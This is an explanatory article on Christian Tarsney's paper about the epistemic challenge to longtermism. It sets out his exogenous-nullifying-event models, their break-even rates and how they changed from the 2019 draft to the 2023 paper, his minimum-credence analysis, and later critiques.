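# Tarsney's exogenous nullifying events and the epistemic challenge to longtermism

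## Longtermism, its prediction problem and the idea of nullifying events, to 2019

Longtermism is the view that, in most of the most important choices people face today, what they ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. Its advocates include the philosophers Nick Beckstead, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have concentrated on one application, reducing existential risk, which is the risk of a catastrophe that would end human civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. An obvious difficulty for longtermism is that people predict the far future badly, if they can predict it at all. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether this difficulty defeats the view. Tarsney first presented the argument in a June 2019 talk at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford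 University, and circulated a draft that October, both under the paper's final title.

Throughout the paper, Tarsney considers a philanthropic organization that can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for instance by supporting research on new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. He compares the options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This is fairly easy to estimate for public health. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at about $3,000, so $1 million saves some 333 lives. At 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life in full health) per life, that comes to 10,000 QALYs. The 2019 draft instead used cash transfers to people in extreme poverty as the benchmark, worth 3,000 QALYs. The value of reducing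 existential risk depends on how much is at stake in the far future and how much $1 million can change that future.

### Why the far future might dominate, and why it might not

A great deal may be at stake, because humanity could last a very long time and spread beyond Earth. Even if it never leaves Earth and dies out when the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life, it could last another 500 million years. Tarsney means this as a cautious estimate of how long civilization could last, not a prediction of how long it will. If humanity's descendants settled other star systems, even while spreading at a small fraction of the speed of light, they would eventually have vastly more resources than anyone has now.

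In the talk, Tarsney quotes Bostrom on the value of such possibilities. Digital minds running on the universe's available energy might live 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom says, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion human lives. His figures actually give 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² life-years, or about 10³⁰ lives of a century each, which is far more than the 10²⁰ lives in his conclusion. With stakes this large, almost no probability seems too small to matter. But the calculation assumes that an action today will still make a difference when most of that value arrives.

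Tarsney gives four reasons to doubt that anyone could foresee such a difference. The first is that political and economic forecasters have a poor record. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that even well-qualified experts do little better than chance in some contexts, and he later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Tarsney thinks this later remark may be too pessimistic, because the experts in Tetlock's data stay significantly above chance.

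Accuracy also falls as the time horizon lengthens. Tarsney gives this reason in the published paper, but not in the talk or the draft. He supports it with a 1979 study of forecasting accuracy by Makridakis and Hibon, a 2013 study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues, and unpublished data from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project that Luke Muehlhauser reported in 2019. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. However, "long-term" here refers to fairly short horizons. Muehlhauser's survey covers forecasts made ten years or more ahead, many of them vague or without probabilities, and Tarsney knows of no comparable data on horizons of more than a century.

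A more theoretical reason to doubt long-run predictions comes from chaotic dynamics. In some complex systems, very small differences in initial conditions produce very large differences later. If the features of human societies that determine an action's long-run effects behave this way, no attainable measurement of the present would be precise enough to predict those effects. Tarsney conceded in the talk that it is uncertain whether they do.

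The last reason is that it is hard to find anyone in history who successfully predicted the future even centuries ahead, let alone their own effect on it. Tarsney allows one possible exception, the founders of family fortunes and dynasties, who may predict better than chance how they will affect distant heirs. The worry is older than longtermism. G. E. Moore wrote in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no one who reasons about consequences would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries.

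This evidence supports the claim that foresight decays, but it doesn't establish how fast, which matters because the stakes also grow with the time horizon. Most of it also concerns forecasts of what will happen, whereas a donor needs to know what difference a donation will make. The draft illustrates this distinction with two examples. Anyone can predict that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars and fewer than 10¹⁰⁰, but nobody can do much about it. Someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can predict a lasting effect of their own choice, since in a billion years some distant region of space will contain photons that would otherwise not have been there, but that effect has no value. Longtermists need to predict how present choices will affect things that matter.

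Tarsney assumes an ethics favourable to longtermism, to test how much the prediction problem alone weakens the case for it. On this view, rational agents assign precise probabilities, constrained by their evidence; only the goodness of outcomes matters, and it consists in total welfare (total welfarist consequentialism); and people should maximize expected value. Tarsney calls this combination expectational utilitarianism. The relevant probabilities are those that the evidence supports for someone with ordinary human powers of reasoning, which excludes conclusions that only an unlimited intellect could draw from it. On empirical questions, Tarsney chooses values that are unfavourable to longtermism but still reasonable. A result in favour of longtermism therefore carries more weight than a result against it, which might only reflect the pessimistic inputs.

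### Differences that last

Tarsney considers only persistent-difference strategies, which are attempts to put the world into a better state that will last, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. The better state is the target state, S, and its absence is not-S. Campaigning for constitutional protection of some right and working to prevent the destruction of civilization are both strategies of this kind. Speeding up economic growth is not, because it may leave people better off at every later date without moving them into a lasting state that they would otherwise have missed.

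The expected value of such a strategy depends on four factors. Importance is how much better it is for the world to be in S than in not-S at a given time. Tractability is how far people can raise the probability of S at some future time. Persistence is the tendency of the world to stay in S once it is there, and complement persistence is its tendency to stay in not-S. If a country would have adopted the constitutional right twenty years later anyway, complement persistence is low, and the campaign gains only twenty years of protection, however secure the right is afterwards. Persistence also has no value without importance. Tarsney gives the example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which may well stay there for a million years without benefiting anyone.

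Tarsney focuses the challenge on persistence and complement persistence for two reasons. First, simple estimates of the value of reducing existential risk exceed anything achievable in the near term by many orders of magnitude, so a successful objection must shrink them by as much. An ongoing chance that the difference will disappear acts like a discount rate, which can shrink the estimates that much over long periods. Plausible pessimism about importance or tractability seems less able to do so. Second, general doubts about importance and tractability affect both the longtermist and the near-term option, while doubts about persistence count specifically against the longtermist one. If societies resist deliberate change, or if people soon get used to improvements and feel no better for them, public health programmes lose value too, and the comparison changes little.

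The second reason is stronger. Importance could also collapse if the good and bad things a surviving civilization might do nearly cancelled out. Tarsney thinks this would take an improbable coincidence but says the worry deserves investigation.

Differences may fail to last because people lack either control or knowledge. On a control challenge, even someone who knew the objective chance of every consequence of every available action could not substantially improve the far future, perhaps because reforms nearly always revert or would nearly always have come soon anyway. On an epistemic challenge, some available actions would raise the far future's expected value, relative to the objective chances, but people cannot tell which. For example, some institutions may become nearly impossible to change after a certain date, and a reformer who knew which ones could act in time.

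Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible, and supports this with a thought experiment. Someone who knew all the chances could write a book of precise instructions for putting civilization on a good course, and include enough new theorems and surprising, correct predictions to persuade the right people to follow it. This person has only ordinary physical abilities, so the rest of humanity must lack knowledge rather than ability. The argument relies on a generous idea of available actions that includes every sequence of words a person could type, so almost any lack of influence counts as ignorance. The diagnosis matters little, though, because the models contain a single set of probabilities and a donor has to act on the available evidence whichever challenge is correct.

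The framing changed considerably between the draft and the published paper. The draft starts from what Tarsney there calls the Pessimistic Thesis. Take any state S that matters, and any two options O₁ and O₂ open to people today. According to the thesis, the difference the choice makes to the probability of S at time t,

|Pr(Sₜ | O₁) − Pr(Sₜ | O₂)|,

decreases as t increases, and does so quickly enough that most of the difference in expected value between people's options lies in the near future. The draft's main argument for the thesis is "Weak Attractors", an attractor being a state that a system tends to stay in once it is there. An intervention may substantially raise the probability of S a hundred years from now and still barely affect it a million years from now, because the world does not stay put.

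The published paper replaces both with epistemic persistence skepticism, the worry that people can hardly identify differences that would last, or ways to make them last, and that simple estimates of longtermist value are therefore far too high. Tarsney now divides the fading of influence between S and not-S, and moves the distinction between control and knowledge from a footnote into the main argument. The draft also listed three other challenges for later work. Two of them, "Neutral Attractors" (states that last but differ little in value) and "Immediate Cluelessness" (no useful foresight even over centuries), are doubts about importance and tractability in the published paper's terms. The third comes from people who reject the assumption of precise probabilities.

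### Exogenous nullifying events

All three versions represent fading influence with exogenous nullifying events, or ENEs. An ENE is a far-future event, independent of the present choice, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the intervention succeeded. In the worked example, the far future begins 1,000 years from now, at a point Tarsney labels t = 0. The target state S is that an intelligent civilization exists in the accessible universe, meaning everything that travellers from Earth could reach at or below the speed of light.

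In one possible history, the grant for pandemic research prevents human extinction, and humanity is alive at t = 0. In a second, nobody makes the grant, and humanity has died out by then. A negative ENE puts the world into not-S. In the example from the talk, humanity survives the thousand years but destroys itself in a war a century later, after which neither history contains a civilization. A positive ENE puts the world into S. For example, a million years after t = 0 in the second history, another intelligent species might evolve on the empty Earth, or an alien civilization might arrive and do what humanity would have done. Both histories would then contain a civilization.

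In both cases, after the first ENE the two histories match in the one respect that the grant aimed to change, and later events affect them alike. The grant therefore produces no further value, but the value already produced remains, which is a century of civilization in the case of the war and a million years in the case of the newcomers.

The positive case works only because Tarsney defines S so broadly. Newcomers cancel the value of human survival if their civilization has the same expected value as humanity's would have had. Anyone who expects it to be much worse or much better will think that human survival still makes some difference.

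Tarsney calls ENEs exogenous because the model assumes their probability doesn't depend on how the donor spends the $1 million. The war in the example therefore counts, even though it begins inside the civilization it destroys. In the model, the grant can raise the chance that humanity reaches t = 0, but it cannot make civilization any safer after that. Tarsney also assumes that ENEs, negative and positive together, occur at a constant average rate, r. The probability that the difference is still there then falls exponentially with time, and the comparison with public health depends on how much value accumulates before the first ENE.

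### Earlier models

Other writers had already modelled the value of reducing extinction risk. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presented a simple model on which that value is large but not overwhelming. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, sets out a model of this kind from Ord's later work. Each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction (here a risk per century, not Tarsney's rate of ENEs). The expected value of the future is then

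V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged, the value of the future rises to v(1 − r + fr)/r, a gain of fv. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only v, the value of one century. The gain does not depend on r because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save.

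In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) builds on unpublished work by Ord and asks what would change this result. For each future period, Sittler multiplies the probability of reaching it, the expected number of morally relevant beings alive in it and the average value of their lives, then adds the products. If risk falls from 10% to 0.1% per century after ten centuries, halving this century's risk adds nearly 20 centuries to civilization's expected duration, compared with half a century under constant risk. Cubic growth through space settlement, which is central to Tarsney's main model, appears only in Sittler's footnotes.

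In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Yew-Kwang Ng discounts future welfare only for the chance that it never occurs, at 0.01% a year or less. Ng finds that a higher probability of extinction can make people either more or less willing to pay to reduce it, and gives the conditions for each. Tarsney observes in the draft that Ng assumes people can permanently lower the annual risk, and leaves out space settlement and positive ENEs.

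Ng, Ord and Sittler mainly sought general results, such as how the value of reducing a risk varies with its level. Tarsney wants a numerical estimate of the value of spending $1 million on reducing existential risk, to compare with the 10,000 QALYs from public health. That estimate requires figures for things like the density of stars and the speed of space settlement, and Tarsney accepts a less elegant model to include them.

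## The two models and their results, from the 2019 draft to the 2023 paper

Tarsney uses two models to estimate the value of the $1 million grant for reducing existential risk. In the cubic growth model, civilization eventually spreads to other stars, and its value grows with the volume of space it has settled. In the steady state model, it never leaves the Solar System, and its value per year stays constant. Both models measure value in valons (V). One valon is the expected benefit of the public health option, so the grant is better if its expected value exceeds 1 V. Tarsney leaves out any benefits the grant produces in the next 1,000 years, such as preventing a smaller pandemic, which favours public health.

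### The cubic growth model

The expected value of the grant, L, is

EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs from t = 0, the start of the far future, to t_f, the time after which the universe can no longer support intelligent life.

The grant raises by p the probability that a civilization exists at t = 0, and the integral is the value of starting the far future with a civilization instead of without one. The expression in square brackets is the value of a civilization per year at time t, with v_e coming from Earth and v_s from each settled star. Settlement starts at time t_l and spreads in all directions at speed s, so by time t it has reached a distance of s(t − t_l). The function n gives the number of stars within that distance. If the density of stars is constant, this number grows with the cube of the distance, and hence of the time since t_l.

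The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that no ENE has occurred by time t. The chance of an ENE in any short interval Δt is about r × Δt, and multiplying the chances of avoiding one in each interval up to t gives e^(−rt). If r is 10⁻⁴ a year, or one ENE expected every 10,000 years, the probability of no ENE is 37% after 10,000 years and 0.0045% after 100,000. This differs from the probability that a civilization exists at time t, which includes cases where newcomers have replaced an extinct humanity.

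This factor discounts each year's value at a rate of r per year, although Tarsney gives future people's welfare no less weight than anyone else's. For any r above zero, the discount eventually outpaces the growth in settled stars, so the expected value is finite even if civilization could last forever. With the published figures, the number of settled stars grows a thousandfold between t = 10,000 and t = 100,000, from about 92,000 to 92 million, while at r = 10⁻⁴ the probability that the grant still makes a difference falls by a factor of about 8,000.

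How soon the discount dominates depends on r. The 2019 draft gives the example of proton decay. If protons have a half-life of 10³⁰ years, a civilization's resources disappear exponentially, but far too slowly to affect a comparison with public health.

Exponential growth in value could exceed the effect of the discount, and standard economic models assume exponential growth. Tarsney replies that consumption grows exponentially in those models, and that each further increase in consumption adds less to a person's welfare. He also assumes that a civilization will eventually convert resources into welfare at a roughly constant rate, so that its total welfare grows only as fast as its territory.

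### Choosing the figures

Tarsney derives p from the amount of work humanity can do. Suppose everyone spent all their working time for the next 1,000 years on making sure that civilization survived them. He regards one percentage point as a very safe lower bound on how much this would raise the probability of survival. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year work 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ hours in 1,000 years. A grant of $1 million employs ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total. If every hour helps equally, then

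p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

He thinks this is almost certainly far too low. Few people work on existential risk, so an extra hour now should achieve more than the average hour would if everyone did. Earlier work also has more time to help, since nothing done 500 years from now can prevent a catastrophe before then. Other estimates are higher. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity could remove at least 1% of this century's risk of extinction from biotechnology. Tarsney calculates that p is then at least 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ or at least 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, depending on which of their estimates of that risk is right. Benjamin Todd estimated the same year that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies that p is at least 10⁻⁷.

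Tarsney concedes that someone could also argue for a lower figure. Society might be so chaotic that nobody can foresee the effects of an intervention even decades ahead, or so deterministic that its course is almost impossible to change. The figure of one percentage point is a judgement, and the results of both models are proportional to it.

Tarsney assumes that the value of civilization on Earth stays at today's level, which he puts at 6 billion QALYs a year, or 6 × 10⁵ V. He leaves out animals, assuming that their total welfare would be about the same with or without a civilization. For other stars, he imagines people much like us living on Earth-like planets, a scenario he calls "Space Opera". He assumes an average of 300 million people per star, which makes v_s 3 × 10⁴ V per year. He admits that this number is fairly arbitrary. It allows for most stars being red dwarfs, many without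 a planet as hospitable as Earth. A civilization that used the whole energy output of its stars to run digital minds could produce vastly more value.

The density of stars is better known. Essentially all of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars lie within 130,000 light years of Earth, so the average density inside that sphere, d_g, is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year. Outside it, Tarsney uses the average density of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which is only 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ stars per cubic light year. Using a single average inside the sphere understates how many stars lie close to the Sun, and so undervalues the first years of settlement. But he also assumes that each star produces its full value as soon as settlers arrive, which overvalues those years.

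Tarsney assumes that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light (s = 0.1c). The main obstacle to higher speeds is the risk of collisions with gas and dust. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that probes could travel between galaxies at well over 0.9c, and the Breakthrough Starshot project aims to send very small probes to nearby stars at about 0.2c. Tarsney admits that 0.1c is less cautious than his other figures. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at about 0.000057c, but if settlement spread that slowly, the model would give almost the same results as one without settlement.

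Settlement begins at t = 0, around the year 3022, and the calculation ends after 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out. Neither date matters much. Unless r is extremely low, the discount makes any further value negligible long before the calculation ends.

### The rate of nullifying events

Tarsney does not choose a value for r, which is the most important parameter and the hardest to estimate. It is approximately the sum of three rates.

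One is the rate of catastrophes that destroy an existing civilization. Surviving the next 1,000 years would be some evidence that the threats humanity faces are not extremely severe. Spreading to other stars should then protect it from nearly all natural disasters, and to some extent from disasters of its own making. These considerations suggest that the rate is low but not how low, and the difference between two low rates can greatly change the chance of surviving for millions of years.

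The other two are the rates at which replacements for an extinct humanity arrive from space or evolve on Earth. Arrivals from space depend on how often intelligent life arises. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that plausible estimates of that frequency span more than 200 orders of magnitude. The rate on Earth is less uncertain, because life here has already passed the early steps, but there is very little evidence on how often human-like intelligence evolves from ordinary mammalian intelligence. The best evidence is that humans exist, which may be misleading because only a species that had evolved intelligence could ask the question.

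Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that replacements of either kind occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ a year. A much higher r would therefore have to come from catastrophes. He assumes that these will be no more frequent in the far future than now, and that the present rate is at most 10⁻² a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is by the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century. If the risk is constant, that is about 6.9 × 10⁻³ a year. Most other estimates imply at least 10⁻⁴. Tarsney also sees no clear reason to rule out a rate of 10⁻²⁰ or less, so he reports results for a wide range of rates.

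Tarsney considers the constant rate a cautious choice because many people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall once humanity has spread into space. Later critics have questioned the constant rate.

### When the grant beats public health

At 0.1c, settlers take 1.3 million years to reach the edge of the 130,000-light-year sphere. If r is about 10⁻⁵ or more, an ENE has almost certainly occurred by then, so nothing that happens outside the Milky Way affects the result. The number of settled stars is then (4/3)π × d_g × s³t³ for the whole period that matters. The integral of e^(−rt) from zero to infinity is 1/r, and that of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so

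EV(L) ≈ p × [v_e/r + 8π × v_s × d_g × s³/r⁴].

With the published figures, 8π × v_s × d_g × s³ is about 0.0166. At r = 10⁻⁴, settlement contributes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 0.0166 × 10¹⁶ = 3.32 V and Earth contributes 0.00012 V. The total matches Tarsney's result of 3.32 V.

The break-even rate is the value of r at which the grant is worth exactly 1 V. Earth's contribution is negligible here too, so

r ≈ (p × 8π × v_s × d_g × s³)^(1/4) = (3.32 × 10⁻¹⁶)^(1/4) ≈ 0.000135 a year.

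The grant has a higher expected value than public health if ENEs are rarer than this, and a lower one if they are more frequent. The following results are from the published paper.

| ENEs per year (r) | Value of the grant | 99% of the value has arrived by |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ V | 542 years |
| 10⁻³ | 3.44 × 10⁻⁴ V | 9,997 years |
| 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 V | 74,407 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.32 V | 100,451 years |
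| 10⁻⁵ | 3.32 × 10⁴ V | 1 million years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.74 × 10⁷ V | 5.6 million years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.49 × 10¹¹ V | 1 billion years |

The value rises at different speeds in different parts of this range. When r is above about 0.003, most of the value comes from Earth, and dividing r by ten multiplies the total by about ten. Between roughly 0.003 and 10⁻⁵, settlement dominates, and dividing r by ten multiplies the total by up to 10,000. The increase then slows because the difference often lasts long enough for settlers to fill the Milky Way and reach the much emptier space beyond. The approximation ignores this emptier space, and at r = 10⁻⁶ it gives seven times the correct value. At still lower rates, stars outside the Milky Way provide most of the value, and the steep increase resumes.

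Tarsney describes the result as mixed. A long-term rate of 0.000135 seems to him at the high end of what is plausible, but within the range of reasonable speculation. Estimates of present-day risk fall on both sides of it. If the far future is as dangerous as the lower estimates imply (10⁻⁴ a year), the grant is about three times as valuable as public health. If Rees's rate continues, it is only about two millionths as valuable. For the grant to be worth more than public health, the far future would have to be about 50 times safer than Rees estimates the present to be.

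Even where the grant is the better option, its value may arrive fairly soon by astronomical standards. At r = 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it arrives within one to two million years. Tarsney concludes that if rates of this order are typical, people should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions.

Much of this value also depends on the difference lasting unusually long. At the break-even rate, the average wait for the first ENE is about 7,400 years, but half of the grant's value comes after about 27,000 years. The chance that no ENE occurs by then is only 2.5%. In most cases where the grant saves civilization, an ENE cancels the difference before settlement has made it very valuable.

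According to Tarsney, the challenge to longtermism comes from low values of p and v_s combined with a high r, and r has the greatest effect of the three. To illustrate this, he sets r to zero, which he says would make the grant worth about 10⁵⁷ V. The published equation and figures instead give about 2 × 10³⁴ V. He warns against taking his number seriously, because the model ignores the expansion of the universe, which matters greatly over such long periods.

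### If civilization stays in the Solar System

Interstellar settlement may turn out to be impossible, or future people may not want it. Removing it from the equation leaves the steady state model:

EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v_e × (1 − e^(−r × t_f))/r.

Tarsney now sets t_f at 500 million years, his conservative estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable. He does this to be cautious, even though he finds it implausible that a civilization could last that long and then die out because it had failed to move to Mars or the moons of Jupiter.

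The grant is worth p × v_e = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ V for each year that the difference lasts. The difference would have to last about 83 million years on average for the grant to be worth 1 V, so the break-even rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This is more than 10,000 times lower than in the cubic growth model. At r = 10⁻⁴, the grant is worth 0.00012 V, compared with 3.32 V with settlement. Tarsney calls the threshold extremely demanding. The yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it even without counting catastrophes, and a civilization confined to one star system is probably more vulnerable to catastrophes too.

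However, the break-even rate in this model is almost exactly p × v_e, so less cautious figures raise it proportionally. Tarsney considers p = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 5,000 times higher and within the range implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates. He also assumes that the Solar System supports 100 times as much value as today, because more people live in it or they live better lives. The break-even rate rises to 10⁻¹⁰ × 6 × 10⁷ = 0.006 a year, and he thinks it entirely realistic for even a planetary civilization to stay below that. With Todd's 10⁻⁷, even today's level of value gives a break-even rate of 0.06, well above the highest rate that Tarsney considers plausible. Without settlement, the comparison depends as much on how far $1 million can reduce the risk as on how long the difference lasts.

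### How the revisions changed the results

Tarsney's revisions show how differently the two models respond to the same change. In the drafts of October 2019 and May 2020, the benchmark was cash transfers (3,000 QALYs), and the break-even rate in the cubic growth model was 0.000182. By April 2022, Tarsney had raised the benchmark to 10,000 QALYs, and the rate had fallen to 0.000135.

The new benchmark is harder to beat. In 2019 Tarsney wanted a typical near-term option. GiveWell rated deworming 19.3 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but he passed over it, partly because the best opportunities of that kind may run out. The new benchmark, vitamin A supplements, had the lowest cost per life saved in GiveWell's estimates at the time.

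To break even, the grant now has to produce 10/3 times as many QALYs. Since its value is proportional to 1/r⁴, r only has to fall by a factor of the fourth root of 10/3, or about 1.35, which takes it from 0.000182 to 0.000135. If he had chosen deworming in 2019, the break-even rate would have been about 0.000087. The break-even rate also varies with the fourth root of p and of v_s, so multiplying either by ten raises it by only about 78%.

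In the steady state model, the break-even rate falls by the full factor of 10/3, from 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the 2019 draft to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in the 2023 paper. With the higher p and the richer Solar System, it falls from 0.02, which is above the highest rate Tarsney considers plausible, to 0.006, which is slightly below the rate Rees's estimate implies.

The 2019 draft also allowed a civilization in the Solar System to last 5 billion years instead of 500 million. This hardly affects the break-even rate, but it greatly affects the grant's maximum value. If ENEs never occurred, the grant would be worth 200 V in the draft and only 6 V in the published paper. Tarsney says that raising the benchmark by one or two orders of magnitude would not change his main conclusions much. That is reasonable for the cubic growth model, where a benchmark 100 times higher would reduce the break-even rate to about 0.000043.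 But in the steady state model with the cautious figures, if the benchmark were just over six times higher, the grant would be worth less than the benchmark at every possible r.

He also corrected the density of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which all three drafts overstate tenfold because the calculation uses 2 × 10¹⁵ stars where the text gives 200 trillion. The error doesn't affect the break-even rate, because at that rate the chance of settlers reaching the edge of the Milky Way before an ENE is about e^(−175). It matters only when the difference lasts long enough for settlers to go much further. At r = 10⁻⁸, the value of the grant falls from 4.39 × 10¹² V in Tarsney's 2022 draft to 4.49 × 10¹¹ V in the published table. The published discussion of uncertainty still uses the old figure.

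## Uncertain parameters and the reliance on tiny probabilities

The results so far give the value of the $1 million grant for one set of figures at a time. A donor doesn't know which set is right and has to average over the possibilities. The grant's value varies by many orders of magnitude across these sets, so the average depends mostly on the most favourable ones, even if they are very unlikely. Tarsney finds that the grant then has a far higher expected value than public health spending, but this result relies on tiny probabilities.

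### Minimum credences

The ideal Bayesian method would give every parameter a full probability distribution. Tarsney avoids this because the result would be highly sensitive to the probabilities assigned to extreme values of r, p and v_s. Nobody has data for estimating those probabilities, and someone who tried to choose cautious distributions could not be confident that they were cautious.

He sets minimum credences instead, a credence being a degree of belief. For each parameter he picks a value favourable to longtermism. He then picks a probability so low that, in his view, anyone who gave less than this to values at least that favourable would be overconfident:

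- 10⁻³ that civilization eventually settles other stars, as in the cubic growth model
- 10⁻³ that r is 10⁻⁶ a year or less
- 10⁻² that settlement spreads at 0.8c or faster
- 10⁻⁶ that each settled star produces 10²⁰ V a year or more.

All four assume that humanity survives the next 1,000 years, and the last three also assume settlement. The value of 10²⁰ V comes from Tarsney's "Dyson Spheres" scenario, in which happy digital minds run on the whole energy output of stars. He uses Bostrom's estimate that the average star could support 10²⁵ such lives at a time. At 10,000 QALYs per valon, that is 10²¹ V a year, so Tarsney's figure is ten times too low, which makes it conservative.

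When only settlement and r are uncertain, the joint credence in settlement and a rate of 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If both hold, the grant is worth 4.74 × 10⁷ V, so this contributes 10⁻⁶ × 4.74 × 10⁷ = 47.4 V. Tarsney gives the remaining probability to the steady state model with r at 10⁻³, which adds only about 0.00001 V. The expected values for other combinations of uncertain parameters are calculated the same way.

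| Favourable assumptions, besides settlement | Joint credence | Minimum value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ V |
| Low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47.4 V |
| High speed | 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ V |
| Dyson spheres | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 V |
| Low r, high speed | 10⁻⁸ | 48.02 V |
| Low r, Dyson spheres | 10⁻¹² | 1.58 × 10¹¹ V |
| High speed, Dyson spheres | 10⁻¹¹ | 6,760 V |
| All three | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ V |

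A low r or Dyson spheres would be enough to put the grant ahead, but settlement and high speed on their own are not. Low r and Dyson spheres together produce nearly all of the combined result.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested much smaller probabilities for Dyson spheres and for speeds of 0.8c, perhaps as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution to the expected value negligible. Tarsney considers this overconfident, because both scenarios need only technologies that look feasible and a motive that is easy to understand. A civilization could use the extra resources to pursue almost any goal. He admits that the credences are partly subjective and encourages readers to try their own. Even the reviewer's probabilities would not change the 47.4 V figure, which requires only settlement at 0.1c and 300 million people per star. That figure falls below 1 V only if the joint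 credence in settlement and a low r is less than about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The table also assumes that, given settlement, r, speed and value per star are independent or their favourable values tend to go together. But a favourable value of one could make a favourable value of another less likely. For example, technology that can harness whole stars might also make catastrophes more frequent. Still, the grant would be worth 1.58 × 10²³ V if r were low and Dyson spheres were built, so even a joint credence of 10⁻²³ in both would be enough to put it ahead.

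Tarsney leaves p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ throughout. A one-in-a-thousand credence in the value of 10⁻⁷ that Todd's estimate implies would raise the expected value of p to about 10⁻¹⁰, which would multiply every figure in the table by about 5,000.

Tarsney notes that similar reasoning might extend to ethics. If people should also maximize expected value when they are unsure which moral theory is right, a small credence in total utilitarianism could determine what they should do, because the far future has such high stakes under that theory. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way. The Dyson spheres scenario raises the same problem, since it is unclear whether simulated minds would matter morally and whether to handle that uncertainty by multiplying their welfare by the probability that they do.

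### How uncertainty lowers the discount rate

Uncertainty about r adds favourable cases to the average. It also makes the effective discount rate fall over time. This rate is the yearly chance of an ENE, given that none has occurred so far.

Suppose a donor gives equal credence to annual ENE rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. The effective rate at t = 0 is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The chance of no ENE in the next 1,000 years is 37% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one. If none occurs, the donor's credence in the higher rate should fall from 50% to 27%, which lowers the effective rate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The effective rate falls to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ after 5,000 years without an ENE and to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, close to the lower rate, after 10,000.

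This has a huge effect in the cubic growth model, where most of the value comes late. The grant's expected value is the average of its values at the two rates, about 24 million V. If the donor instead used the average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ throughout, the grant would seem to be worth about 0.005 V. A single best estimate of r can therefore give the wrong answer even if it is the correct average. This result doesn't require the world to become safer, since r is constant under both hypotheses.

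### If settled stars contain more suffering than happiness

The figures in the table are true minimums only if the possibilities they omit do not have negative value overall. Neither r nor the speed of settlement can be negative, but the value per star can. In a footnote, Tarsney assumes that if the value per star is below the Dyson figure, its expected value is at least zero.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry challenge this assumption in a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compare a modestly good future worth 10⁴ V per star per year with two bad ones. In the milder one, worth −10⁴ V, settlers might take factory farming with them. In the worse one, worth −10²⁰ V, they use Dyson spheres to run minds that suffer. The worse future outweighs the good one if it is more than 10⁴/10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶ times as likely. The critique gives this threshold as 10⁻¹⁴, which doesn't follow from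 its own figures. Using Tarsney's value of 3 × 10⁴ V for the good future raises the threshold only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The correction strengthens the objection, because a smaller probability of vast suffering is enough to make the assumption false.

Friedman and colleagues nevertheless concede that this need not change the paper's outcome, because the chance of vast happiness may outweigh the chance of vast suffering. With the minimum credence in happy Dyson spheres alone, the grant is worth 1,110 V. An equally intense bad scenario would reduce that to between 0 and 1 V only if it were at least 99.9% as likely as the good one, but no more likely. This supports Tarsney's view that near-exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence.

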